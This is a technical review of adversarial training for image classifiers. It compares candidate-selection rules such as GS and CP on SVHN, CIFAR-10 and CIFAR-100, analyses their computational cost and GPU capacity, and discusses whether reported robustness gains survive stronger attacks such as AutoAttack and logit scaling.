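| Budget | N-FGSM, PreActResNet18 | N-FGSM, WideResNet28-10 | PGD-10, PreActResNet18 | PGD-10, WideResNet28-10 |
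|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 4/255 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 6/255 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 8/255 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 10/255 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

The headline figure is the largest of these 20 differences, which average 6.3 points. All 20 are positive, so the improvement on SVHN is very unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. Its size is less certain because it varies irregularly with the budget and the network. With PGD-10 at 8/255, the smaller network gained more than the larger one.

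A weak baseline probably accounts for part of the 13 points. Higher capacity normally helps adversarial training, but the single-candidate WideResNet28-10 models on SVHN were less robust at 8/255 than the much smaller PreActResNet18 models, by 2.1 points with N-FGSM and 1.4 points with PGD-10. The training settings may not have suited the larger network.

N-FGSM is also harder to use with WideResNet28-10 on SVHN. De Jorge and colleagues found that their default settings failed at budgets of 10/255 and 12/255, and they had to reduce the step size. The defaults worked for them at 8/255, but in Wu and colleagues' experiments the N-FGSM baseline was already 9.6 points behind PGD-10 at that budget. GS may partly repair a single-step attack that is close to failing, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since GS also helped PGD-10.

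### The baseline on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, GS improved robust accuracy at all eight budgets. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 3.8 points with N-FGSM and from 0.3 to 3.3 with PGD-10. Gains were less consistent on WideResNet28-10. At a budget of 16/255, GS added 3.3 points with PGD-10 but nothing with N-FGSM (26.02% against 26.17%).

For both attacks on the smaller network, the largest gain came at 8/255, the budget that most papers use for comparisons. The N-FGSM baseline looks unusually low at this budget:

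| Budget | One candidate: robust accuracy (%) | GS: robust accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.44 | 65.62 | 1.2 |
| 6/255 | 55.26 | 56.48 | 1.2 |
| 8/255 | 44.43 | 48.24 | 3.8 |
| 10/255 | 40.86 | 43.06 | 2.2 |
| 12/255 | 36.58 | 38.98 | 2.4 |

The baseline lost 10.8 points between 6/255 and 8/255 but only 3.6 between 8/255 and 10/255. If its robust accuracy declined smoothly with the budget, it would be about 47% or 48% at 8/255. GS has a smaller dip there. Judging by the neighbouring budgets, a typical gain at 8/255 would be nearer 2 points than 4.

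De Jorge and colleagues' own result supports the same conclusion. They trained the same type of network with N-FGSM on one candidate, for 30 epochs instead of 75, and reached 48.12% robust accuracy at 8/255. That is 3.7 points above Wu and colleagues' baseline and almost equal to the GS model's 48.24%. Their test was also harder, because it ran the 50-step PGD attack from ten starting points, and they did not choose the best checkpoint on the test set. A different training schedule therefore added about as much robustness as GS did, although the GS model had higher clean accuracy, at 84.74% against 80.58%.

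The gap between the two N-FGSM baselines was smaller at 10/255, where de Jorge and colleagues reached 41.56% and Wu and colleagues 40.86%. GS beat both with 43.06%. Extra candidates are not the only way to improve this baseline, since de Jorge and colleagues reached 44.97% under their harder test by adding GAT, a penalty term from earlier work on single-step training. Nobody has tested whether GS would still help N-FGSM under the better schedule or alongside such a penalty.

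### Why GS fails on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, GS was less robust than the baseline in 30 of 32 comparisons, which covered two networks, two attacks and eight budgets. Its largest loss of clean accuracy was 7.9 points, for PreActResNet18 with PGD-10 at 8/255, where it also lost 2.1 points under attack. These results contradict the abstract's claim that Batch-in-Batch models "consistently have higher adversarial accuracy". The paper's conclusion is more cautious and describes the method as sensitive to the amount of data, the budget and the network.

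Wu and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the loss of easy images, which would matter most when each class has few examples. The gains are indeed largest on SVHN, which has about 7,300 training images per class, and smallest on CIFAR-100, but the three datasets also differ in number of classes and difficulty.

The results at different budgets are a rough check on this explanation. Attacks fail more often at smaller budgets, so GS discards more images and should do more harm. The WideResNet28-10 results fit this prediction. At 2/255, where about half of the test images resist the attack, GS reduced robust accuracy by 2.8 points with N-FGSM and 3.4 with PGD-10. At 16/255, where only about one in seven resists, the losses were 0.1 and 0.2 points. The pattern was the opposite for PreActResNet18 with N-FGSM, which lost 1.8 points at 2/255 and 3.1 at 16/255.

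On SVHN at 2/255, more than 85% of test images resist the attack, so GS must discard most of the training images late in training. It still gained 2.3 to 3.3 points. Discarding easy images is therefore not harmful in itself, which fits the idea that it hurts only when each class has few examples. Training on a reduced CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, would test this directly. If GS then stopped helping, the amount of data would be the likely cause. If it still helped, the number of classes or the changing size of the update would be better explanations.

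On CIFAR-100, CP was more robust than the baseline in 31 of the 32 comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. No single difference of this size would be convincing, but chance alone would rarely produce so many in the same direction. Because CP keeps one candidate for every image, neither a larger update nor a different weighting of the images can explain the gain. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that using several candidates can help by itself, although the Latin hypercube starts may have contributed. The gain did not extend to SVHN with WideResNet28-10, where CP was below the baseline in six of ten comparisons.

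### The effect of raising m

Wu and colleagues varied the number of candidates per input, m, on SVHN at 8/255 with WideResNet28-10 and N-FGSM. As m grew, all three rules eventually gave higher robust accuracy than single-candidate training, which implies that at least one rule needed more than a few candidates. CP improved only slightly, while BG began below GS and gradually caught up.

As m increased, clean accuracy fell under GS and rose under BG. Wu and colleagues attribute this to BG's clean images, which keep the model from training only on perturbed ones. This explains why the two rules differ, but not why the difference grows with m. Clean images make up a smaller share of BG's pool as m increases, so the two rules should give more similar results, as they did for robust accuracy.

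Anyone using GS on SVHN can therefore expect more candidates to lower clean accuracy somewhat. No equivalent experiment exists for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the best m for those datasets is unknown. On CIFAR-100, a larger m could reduce the damage from GS, because GS drops an image only if all m attacks fail.

### Loss surfaces and confidence

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to smoother loss surfaces and less confident predictions. Their main loss-surface plot is for one CIFAR-10 image of a frog, and an appendix adds plots for ten other images. Pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, vary in these plots by up to 0.1 (25.5/255) in each of two directions. This is more than three times the test attack's limit of 8/255, so much of the smoothness shown lies outside the region the attack can reach.

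N-FGSM's wider range weakens Wu and colleagues' other evidence for smoothness, that N-FGSM and PGD-10 fooled the GS models about equally often. The larger perturbation can make up for N-FGSM's weaker search, so the success rates can be similar even if there is some curvature. Late in training, N-FGSM fooled the GS model trained with PGD-10 slightly more often than PGD-10 did, which they attribute to the wider range. The comparison with the baselines is still informative, because the two attacks' success rates diverged on those models.

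All these measurements come from CIFAR-10, where GS improves robustness. Repeating them on CIFAR-100 would test the explanation better. GS lowers confidence almost by design, so its CIFAR-100 models are probably less confident too. If they also have smoother loss surfaces but are still less robust than the baselines, neither property is enough to explain the gains on the other datasets.

### What the experiments isolate

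CP and GS select from the same kind of candidate table, so comparing them shows how much the gain depends on how a rule chooses candidates for the weight update. On SVHN with WideResNet28-10 and N-FGSM, CP added 0.5 points and GS added 13.3. Choosing one version of each image therefore explains little of the largest gain. CP picks almost at random among the successful candidates, so a better rule for choosing one version might have added more.

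GS differs from CP in which images enter the update, how much each one counts and how many samples the update contains. The number of samples can affect the result even without any selection. *AttackRider*, introduced in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Underutilized GPU*, uses spare computing capacity to attack several batches at once. Updating the model on all of them together enlarged the training batch and did not preserve the model's performance. With GS, the number of samples per update also changes during training, so it could help at one stage and hurt at another.

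The experiment with different values of m does not separate these effects either. A larger m provides more candidates but also puts more samples into each GS update, so an improvement with m could come from either change. Reweighting the images is a less likely explanation, because its average effect should be nearly the same at any m.

Wu and colleagues do not report four controls that would help to separate the causes:

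- Training on all m candidates of every image would show the effect of a larger update without selection.
- Keeping one of the m candidates at random would show whether CP's small gains come from its selection rule or from other changes, such as the joint starting points.
- Keeping the highest-loss candidate of each image would show the value of harder examples when every image still counts once.
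- Keeping a random set of candidates, as many as GS would have kept at that step, would show whether it matters that the model misclassifies them.

The paper's discussion of m also does not address GS at m = 1 separately. If most of the SVHN gain remained at m = 1, the additional attacks would be largely unnecessary.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) uses a control of this kind to test a method for choosing inputs. The method attacks only the quarter of each batch closest to the decision boundary, and the experiments compare it with attacking a random quarter, every image, or none. Both quarters contain the same number of images, so any advantage over the random one must come from the choice of images.

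De Jorge and colleagues replaced the rule behind CP, Kim and colleagues' search for the shortest successful perturbation, with a perturbation of random length. The random version avoided catastrophic overfitting at every budget they tried and was more robust than Kim and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The original method still collapsed at large budgets, even with twice as many test points as Kim and colleagues had used.

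## What several candidates cost in computation

Training the Batch-in-Batch models took more computation than training their baselines. Whether the extra robustness is worthwhile depends on how much more computation it took and on what the same computation could have achieved if used differently.

### Counting the passes

A forward pass computes a network's prediction, and a backward pass computes gradients. A common rule of thumb counts a forward pass as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2, whereas Kim and colleagues counted each as 1. Suppose the trainer makes m candidates per input with K attack steps each, and the selection rule keeps s of them on average. For each input, one training step then takes:

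- 3mK units for the attacks, since every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass
- m units for the predictions that the selection rule uses
- 3s units for the weight update.

Single-candidate training takes 3K units for the attack and 3 for the update. The ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{3mK+m+3s}{3K+3}.$$

With m = 4 and s = 2, this is 22/6, or about 3.7, for a one-step attack such as N-FGSM. For PGD-10 it is 130/33, or about 3.9. As K grows, the attacks take up nearly all the computation and the ratio approaches m for any selection rule. With a one-step attack, the rule matters more:

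| Rule, with m = 4 | Candidates kept per input (s) | Cost with N-FGSM | Cost with PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, or CP | 1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| GS when 90% fool the model | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GS when 50% fool the model | 2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| GS when 10% fool the model | 0.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Plain average (no selection pass) | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Kim and colleagues' original method takes much less computation because its candidates share one attack gradient. With four candidates on a line, it takes 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 units, or 1.7 times as much as ordinary single-step training. GS with one candidate per image would take slightly less than ordinary training, since it skips part of the update. The control run missing from the Batch-in-Batch experiments would therefore have needed little computation.

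The count slightly overestimates the computation for the attacks. An attack needs the gradient with respect to the image but not the weights, so software can skip about half of the backward pass. Correcting for this lowers the ratio for N-FGSM from 3.7 to 3.6 and hardly changes the ratio for PGD-10.

### Measured step times

Wu and colleagues timed training steps for a PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM with GS and m = 4 took about twice as long per step as plain N-FGSM, far less than the calculated 3.7 times. They attribute this to the graphics processor (GPU) running the attack on all the copies at once, and to GS keeping fewer candidates as the model improves.

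The smaller update alone cannot explain the difference. Even if GS kept no candidates, the attacks and selection passes would take 16 units against 6, a ratio of 2.7. The GPU must therefore have taken less than four times as long to process four copies as to process one.

Their other timings suggest the same. With GS, a step took 0.160 seconds with N-FGSM and 0.651 seconds with PGD-10, 4.1 times as long. If half of the candidates fool the model, counting passes predicts a ratio of 5.9 for any m, so part of each step evidently takes a fixed time.

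### Spare capacity on the GPU

*Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU* (Zhan, Wang and Xiong, 2025) measured the fixed time that each call to an attack spends launching programs on the GPU, allocating memory and synchronising the processors. When the batch is small, these tasks take longer than the calculations, so adding images barely lengthens the call. Above a certain batch size, the time grows in proportion to the number of images.

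They located this point for PGD-10 with a normal batch of 128 CIFAR-sized images:

| Network | Hardware | Batches attacked before the time starts to grow |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11 million weights) | Four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs | 6 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (46 million weights) | Four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.125 |

With the small network on four GPUs, attacking 768 images takes about as long as attacking 128, so using six candidates per image adds almost nothing to the attack time. With the large network on one GPU, the time starts to grow at 16 images, and each extra copy of a normal batch adds the full time needed to attack that batch.

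On this basis, by a rough calculation for Batch-in-Batch, N-FGSM with GS would take (3 + 1 + 3)/6, or about 1.2, times as long as plain N-FGSM if the GPU had room for all four copies at every stage. With no spare room, it would take 3.7 times as long. The measured factor of two would fit a GPU with room for about 1.8 batches, which is plausible given Zhan and colleagues' range.

Larger images use up the capacity quickly. On the four GPUs, a ResNet-18 had room for six batches of 32 × 32 images but only two of 64 × 64 images. Zhan and colleagues also tested three networks on 224 × 224 images, the usual size for ImageNet, and none had room for two batches. Larger batches have the same effect, because the limit applies to the total number of images. If the limit is 768, a batch of 768 leaves no room for a second copy. Zhan and colleagues exclude the leading robust models from the intended uses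 of their method because those models combine large networks with large batches.

Even when there is spare capacity, using it for extra candidates has a cost, because it could process other images instead. AttackRider, Zhan and colleagues' method, does this in three steps:

1. Attack b batches in one call, with one candidate per image.
2. Shuffle the attacked images and divide them into b batches of the original size.
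3. Make b ordinary weight updates, one for each batch.

If an attack takes σ times as long as an update, the predicted speedup is

$$\frac{b\sigma+b}{\sigma+b}.$$

For PGD-10, σ is about 10, so attacking six batches at once should make training 4.1 times as fast. The measured speedup was 3.4, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was almost unchanged (46.77% against 46.72%), even though the later updates use candidates made for slightly older weights. The images had to be divided into batches again for the updates, because robust accuracy fell to 42.58% when Zhan and colleagues made a single update on all six batches.

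A GPU with room for six batches can make six candidates for each image in one batch, or one candidate for each image in six batches. Making more candidates may improve the model, while processing more batches at once shortens training.

### Memory

Memory can run out even when the GPU has spare processing capacity. During an attack, the GPU stores the outputs of the network's layers until the backward pass has used them, and attacking m copies together multiplies this storage by m. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, one early layer outputs 65,536 numbers per image, about 21 times as many as the image contains. For 512 copies in 32-bit precision, that layer alone takes about 134 megabytes, and the network's many other layers need memory too.

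All 512 candidates fit in about 6 megabytes, so a trainer who runs out of memory can attack the copies one after another and keep only the finished images. Peak memory during the attack then stays near that of single-candidate training, but the GPU no longer processes the copies in parallel, so the time per step moves towards the calculated 3.7 or 3.9 times.

The trainer can also compute the weight update by adding up gradients from smaller groups of candidates. This gives the same result as one large group, except in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using averages over the images processed together. Most of the networks in these experiments use it, so the grouping can slightly change the result.

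Methods that compare weight gradients need extra memory. Danskin's Descent Direction stores one full gradient for each of the m attacked batches. At 32-bit precision, each gradient takes 44 megabytes for the ResNet-18 and 184 megabytes for the WideResNet-34-10.

### N-FGSM with several candidates against PGD-10

On WideResNet28-10, N-FGSM with GS was more robust than single-candidate PGD-10 on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. With m = 4 and half of the candidates fooling the model, it also needs less computation, at 22 units per image compared with 33 for PGD-10. At m = 6, the two need the same amount.

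The time saved may be greater on a GPU with spare capacity. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18, PGD-10 training took 4.5 times as long as plain N-FGSM. If GS doubles the training time of N-FGSM, as Wu and colleagues measured, it would still take less than half as long as PGD-10.

This estimate combines timings from different machines, and Wu and colleagues measured theirs on PreActResNet18, where N-FGSM with GS was slightly less robust than PGD-10. GS did better on WideResNet28-10, but that network is much larger and leaves less of the GPU idle, so a saving of about a third is the safer expectation there.

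### Other uses of the same computation

Twenty-two units would also allow more attack steps on a single candidate. PGD-6 takes 21 units, so comparing N-FGSM with GS to PGD-6 is fairer than comparing it to plain N-FGSM. PGD-10 with four candidates takes as much computation as a single attack of about 42 steps, but the extra steps would probably achieve little, since the loss levels off after a few.

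The extra computation could also go to longer training. By calculation, 75 epochs with m = 4 take as much computation as 275 epochs of ordinary N-FGSM, but more epochs on the same images can reduce robust test accuracy through robust overfitting. A better schedule may help more. De Jorge and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with one candidate and nearly matched the robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' GS model on CIFAR-10, although the GS model had higher clean accuracy. If the GS model used m = 4, its training took five to nine times as much computation, depending on whether one uses the measured or the calculated figure.

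Zhan and colleagues report what other single-candidate methods achieve in a given time. All of these runs used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. TDAT is a single-step method with a loss similar to that of TRADES. The last three rows use AttackRider with six batches per attack.

| Training method | Time relative to N-FGSM | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
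| N-FGSM | 1.0 | 83.59 | 46.53 | 43.60 |
| TDAT | 1.6 | 83.17 | 53.76 | 46.81 |
| PGD-10 | 4.5 | 84.76 | 49.95 | 46.72 |
| TRADES | 5.1 | 81.14 | 52.53 | 48.72 |
| N-FGSM with AttackRider | 0.7 | 83.67 | 45.65 | 43.29 |
| PGD-10 with AttackRider | 1.3 | 83.99 | 50.07 | 46.77 |
| TRADES with AttackRider | 1.8 | 82.59 | 52.26 | 48.82 |

GS doubles the training time of N-FGSM, making it slower than TDAT or TRADES with AttackRider. Switching from N-FGSM to these methods raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.2 and 5.2 points respectively, so both are worth trying before adding candidates when training a small network on powerful hardware. On a fully loaded GPU, AttackRider doesn't speed up TRADES, so TDAT is the main alternative there.

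### Larger models and generated data

The most robust CIFAR-10 models are so robust because of their scale. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, and found an average robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255. The best model, a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. MeanSparse is applied after adversarial training and suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, so most of the robustness comes from the training itself.

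Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe how training of this kind reaches 74%. They trained a large WideResNet on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They attacked each training image with ordinary ten-step PGD, used the TRADES loss, and averaged the weights over the course of training.

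To find the best use of a given amount of computation, they trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. With good synthetic images, the best network size grew in proportion to computation to the power 0.56, and the best number of images to the power 0.43. Using four PGD candidates per image takes about four times the computation of using one. The same increase would be best spent on a network 2.2 times as large and 1.8 times as many images. With the poorest images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, which would mean a network about 2.8 times as large and 1.5 times as many images.

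In the runs behind these estimates, the network generally saw each synthetic image only once. Runs with more computation used new images rather than more versions of old ones. This agrees with the earlier variance calculation, in which adding images was better than adding candidates per image.

Adding computation also has limits. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is about their estimate of human performance, and that matching humans with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that accuracy under AutoAttack grows much more slowly with computation than clean accuracy does in ordinary training. Training with synthetic data scaled better.

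Neither study tested several candidates per image. Using several may be more helpful where good synthetic data is unavailable. Zhan and colleagues note, for example, that generated data for tables of numbers tends to be poor. For CIFAR-10, the evidence for using larger networks and more images is much stronger than the evidence for using several candidates.

### Attacking fewer inputs

Other researchers reduce the number of attacks. If a method attacks a share r of each batch and trains on the remaining images unperturbed, its attacks take an average of 3rK units per image instead of 3K. With r = 25% and PGD-10 (K = 10), that is 7.5 units instead of 30.

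The saving depends on choosing the images before the attack. In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2022) instead attack every image, pool the clean and attacked versions, and then update the weights on the half of the pool with the highest loss. This resembles BG with m = 1, except that it keeps a fixed share and selects by loss rather than by whether the model errs. Robust accuracy hardly changed, but total training time fell by only 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds. Counting passes, a 20-step attack takes 60 of about 66 units, so halving the backward pass of the update saves only about 3%.

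*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* selects a quarter of each batch, mostly images near the decision boundary, and runs PGD only on those. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-40 was 40.25%, compared with 38.02% when PGD attacked every image and 30.23% when it attacked a random quarter. Training time fell by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, though the paper describes this as nearly a twofold reduction.

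Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that a model can be confident about an image and still change its prediction sharply nearby. They therefore make one randomly augmented version x̃ of each image and compute

$$\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde x)\rVert_2}{\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_2+\eta},$$

where f gives the logits and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PGD then attacks only the 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores. In their theory, x̃ lies close to x. Flips and shifts usually move an image much farther than an 8/255 perturbation can, so in practice the score does not directly measure stability within the perturbation budget.

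These are their results on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, for methods that select 20% of the examples:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-50 (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on every image | 73.87 | 36.09 | 18.73 |
| Random selection | 71.44 | 31.95 | not reported |
| Mendonça and colleagues' rule | 44.66 | 29.52 | 24.18 |
| Selection near the decision boundary | 73.56 | 31.92 | 99.94 |
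| Augmentation-guided selection | 74.40 | 38.49 | 16.13 |

Augmentation-guided selection beat full PGD training by 2.4 points while attacking 20% of the images. Attacking 30% of the images gave gains of 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 points on Tiny ImageNet.

The baselines in both papers are weak, however. Wu and colleagues trained the same type of network with PGD-10 and reached 48.44% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, 12 points more than Asante and colleagues' full PGD run. Asante and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached only 83.46% clean accuracy, while Bunzel lists 93.02% for a standard ResNet-18. Their runs may have been too short for full PGD training to catch up, and unperturbed images can help a model learn faster early on, so it is uncertain whether selective training would still do better with a full schedule.

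In the rerun, choosing images near the decision boundary no longer beat random selection on CIFAR-10 and took five times as long as full PGD training. Scoring the images by this rule needs only one forward pass, so the slowdown probably comes from the code.

The time saved by augmentation-guided selection is also hard to judge. It was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number of images, all the same size, and the method took about 16 minutes on both. Full PGD training took 18.73 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 36.63 minutes on CIFAR-100, so the larger saving probably reflects a difference in how the baseline ran.

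Attacking only part of each batch can save no time when the GPU has spare capacity. If the GPU has room for six batches, attacking part of one batch takes as long as attacking all of it. Zhan and colleagues found that BulletTrain, which attacks about 20% to 40% of each batch, took 7% longer than full PGD training on CIFAR-10. BulletTrain became much faster once AttackRider filled the GPU with images from several batches.

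### Reusing calculations between attack steps

In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2026) keep every image and every attack step but skip parts of the calculation. They observed that after the first few PGD steps, the values inside a network change very little from one step to the next, especially in adversarially trained models. Their attack reuses a layer's previous output if the layer's input has changed by less than a set fraction.

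When a layer's output is reused, the stored value no longer depends on the current image, so the usual calculation would give the attack a zero gradient through that layer. Hou and colleagues avoid this by passing the gradient at the stored output backwards through the layer, as if the network had just computed that output.

During training, the threshold started at 10% and fell to zero over 200 epochs, so the attacks were rough at first and gradually became exact. With the preferred schedule, the threshold was below 3% by the middle of training. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 but recovered as the attacks became more exact. The best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those of ordinary PGD training, with less than 30% of the computation.

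That figure is the share of full layer calculations that the attack carries out. Hou and colleagues do not report it as running time. The actual time saved may be smaller, since the GPU still has to compare each layer's inputs and store old outputs. The method saves no computation in N-FGSM, which has only one step.

### Combining the two approaches

One could attack only a quarter of the batch and make four candidates per image, which takes as many attacks as making one candidate for every image. A forward pass to score the images and another to select among the candidates raise the total from 3K + 3 units per image in ordinary adversarial training to 3K + 5, which is 6% more for PGD-10 and 33% more for N-FGSM.

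This arrangement keeps the attacked batch at its normal size, which suits a GPU without spare capacity. It also uses the extra attacks on images where they are most likely to matter, since four attacks on an image that the model classifies securely will usually all fail. However, the scoring rule may miss vulnerable images, and the rerun by Asante and colleagues suggests that such rules can be unreliable. A less drastic version would give every image one candidate and add more only for the uncertain ones. BulletTrain already has a similar option, which runs a much shorter attack on images that seem robust.

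Reusing layer outputs could reduce computation further. If it cut the attacks to 30% of their usual computation, PGD-10 with four candidates and s = 2 would take 46 units, or 1.4 times as much as single-candidate training instead of 3.9 times. Each candidate's attack would have to reuse its own outputs. Two random starts for a CIFAR-10 image are typically 1.42 apart, while one PGD step of 2/255 moves the image by at most 0.43, so one candidate's stored outputs would poorly approximate another's.

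None of these papers tests such a combination. A useful experiment would fix the total training time on one machine and compare four candidates each for a quarter of the images with one candidate each for all of them.

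## Whether the gains survive stronger tests

Wu and colleagues tested every Batch-in-Batch model's robustness with 50-step PGD, an attack that gradient masking can defeat. Two other training methods, one that favours hard inputs and one that combines several candidates, lost most or all of their measured advantage when researchers adjusted the attack.

### How low confidence can mislead PGD

PGD follows the gradient of cross-entropy. If v_q is the lead of a wrong class q over the correct class and p_q is the model's probability for q, this gradient is

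$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{q\neq y}p_q\,\nabla_x v_q .$$

Each wrong class pulls the attack towards itself with a strength equal to that class's probability. But the attack succeeds if the model predicts any one wrong class, so pushing towards the others is mostly wasted effort.

Suppose a model has ten classes, and the strongest wrong class has a logit 0.2 below the true class's, while the other eight are 0.7 below. The strongest wrong class then gets 17% of the wrong classes' weight in the loss gradient. If the attacker multiplies all the logits by 10, the gaps grow to 2 and 7, and that share rises to 95%. The predictions stay the same, but the attack now concentrates on the strongest wrong class. PGD's sign function discards the size of the gradient, but it does not correct how the gradient weights the classes.

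GS lowers the model's confidence, which probably means the logits are closer together. PGD may then divide its search among many classes and miss errors. Very high confidence is also a problem, because it makes the probabilities of the wrong classes so small that the computer rounds parts of the gradient to zero.

AutoAttack guards against both problems with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a target class t, as Melis, Scionis and colleagues explain in *Less Is More?*, one of its two PGD versions maximises

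$$-\frac{f_y-f_t}{f_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(f_{(3)}+f_{(4)}\big)},$$

where f₍₁₎, f₍₃₎ and f₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally. The attack also runs separately for each of the likeliest wrong classes, so they do not compete for the same perturbation.

GS could also leave a weakness that PGD-50 only partly exposes. Ordinary training keeps widening the margin on candidates that the model already classifies correctly, while GS stops at the boundary. Many images may therefore be only just safe from the training attack, and a slightly better attack could fool the model on all of them.

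### What the Batch-in-Batch tests leave open

Neither the preprint nor the abstract of the journal version reports accuracy under AutoAttack. Results for other methods suggest how much the gains could change. In Zhan and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, ordinary N-FGSM and PGD-10 models each lost about 3 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, but the single-step method TDAT lost 7, so its lead over N-FGSM shrank from 7.2 points to 3.2. The largest gain from GS on CIFAR-10 is 3.8 points, which a similar 4-point reduction would remove.

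Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set adds another uncertainty. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. If robust accuracy varies between late epochs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 20 epochs therefore overstates it by about 0.9 points, and with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, by about 2.8. GS has noisier late updates than ordinary training, so this choice alone could give it a lead of a point or more. The overstatement is probably smaller in practice, because neighbouring epochs have similar weights. Choosing by PGD accuracy also favours the epochs whose gradients are least useful to PGD.

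The reported gain on CIFAR-10 is in doubt even without a stronger attack, because most of it could come from a baseline that Wu and colleagues had not tuned well. The single-candidate N-FGSM model that de Jorge and colleagues trained on PreActResNet18 nearly matched GS on that network. That smaller model also beat N-FGSM with GS on the much larger WideResNet28-10, with 48.12% robust and 80.58% clean accuracy against 47.11% and 76.09%.

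### GAIRAT's lead under PGD

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which, like GS, gives more weight to hard inputs. It makes one candidate per image and counts the PGD steps before the model misclassifies the image. The fewer the steps, the larger the image's weight in the update. The weights average 1 over the training set. All images count equally during an initial period, because the step count is not very informative until the model has learned reasonable boundaries.

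Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and attacked it with a slightly modified PGD that multiplies the logits by a constant before computing the loss. They then tested the resulting images on the unmodified model. They compared GAIRAT with standard PGD training and friendly adversarial training, using WideResNet-32-10 networks and a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. PGD+ is a stronger test with 40 steps and five random starts. Accuracies are percentages, and those in the first three columns come from the methods' own papers.

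| Training method | Clean images | PGD-20 | PGD+ | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 | 52.61 | 49.96 |
| Friendly | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 | 68.63 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 | 43.89 | 43.27 |

GAIRAT was 7.0 points more robust than standard training under PGD-20, but 2.8 points less robust when each method was scored by its lowest accuracy across the attacks tested.

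Scaling up the logits weakened the attack on the other two models, so no single factor suits every model. Of the factors Hitaj and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100, 1 worked best against standard and friendly training and 10 worked best against GAIRAT. Adding steps did not substitute for scaling, since even PGD with 200 very fine steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. The 50 steps in the Batch-in-Batch tests therefore give little protection against this problem.

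Hitaj and colleagues think the larger logits restore vanished gradients, but when a model is already confident and correct, multiplying its logits makes the gradients smaller. More likely, GAIRAT's logits were too close together, so ordinary PGD pulled towards many classes at once. This would also explain why the same factor weakened the attack on the other models, whose logits were already far enough apart.

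GAIRAT's published accuracy is 59% under AutoAttack and 53.76% under PGD, but the two figures come from different models. The 59% is for a model trained with additional pseudo-labeled images, whose labels were predicted by another model. Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the model trained only on CIFAR-10, though they suspected that it would be vulnerable. AutoAttack would probably reduce that model's accuracy to about 43% or less, because it includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

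GS takes the same idea further than GAIRAT by giving the easiest images no weight. Wu and colleagues also found that it lowered the models' confidence. Both are good reasons to suspect that GS has the same weakness, but nobody has tested a GS model with scaled logits.

### Danskin's Descent Direction on text

Raina and colleagues found the opposite problem, extreme overconfidence, in a method that does combine several candidates. They used Danskin's Descent Direction to train the film-review classifier from their FreeLB comparison. This method mixes the candidates' gradients and then rescales the result to a fixed length (gradient normalisation). Each update used three candidates from three PGD steps on the word embeddings. Accuracy under PWWS, a word-replacement attack, rose from 20.42% with ordinary training to 61.07%.

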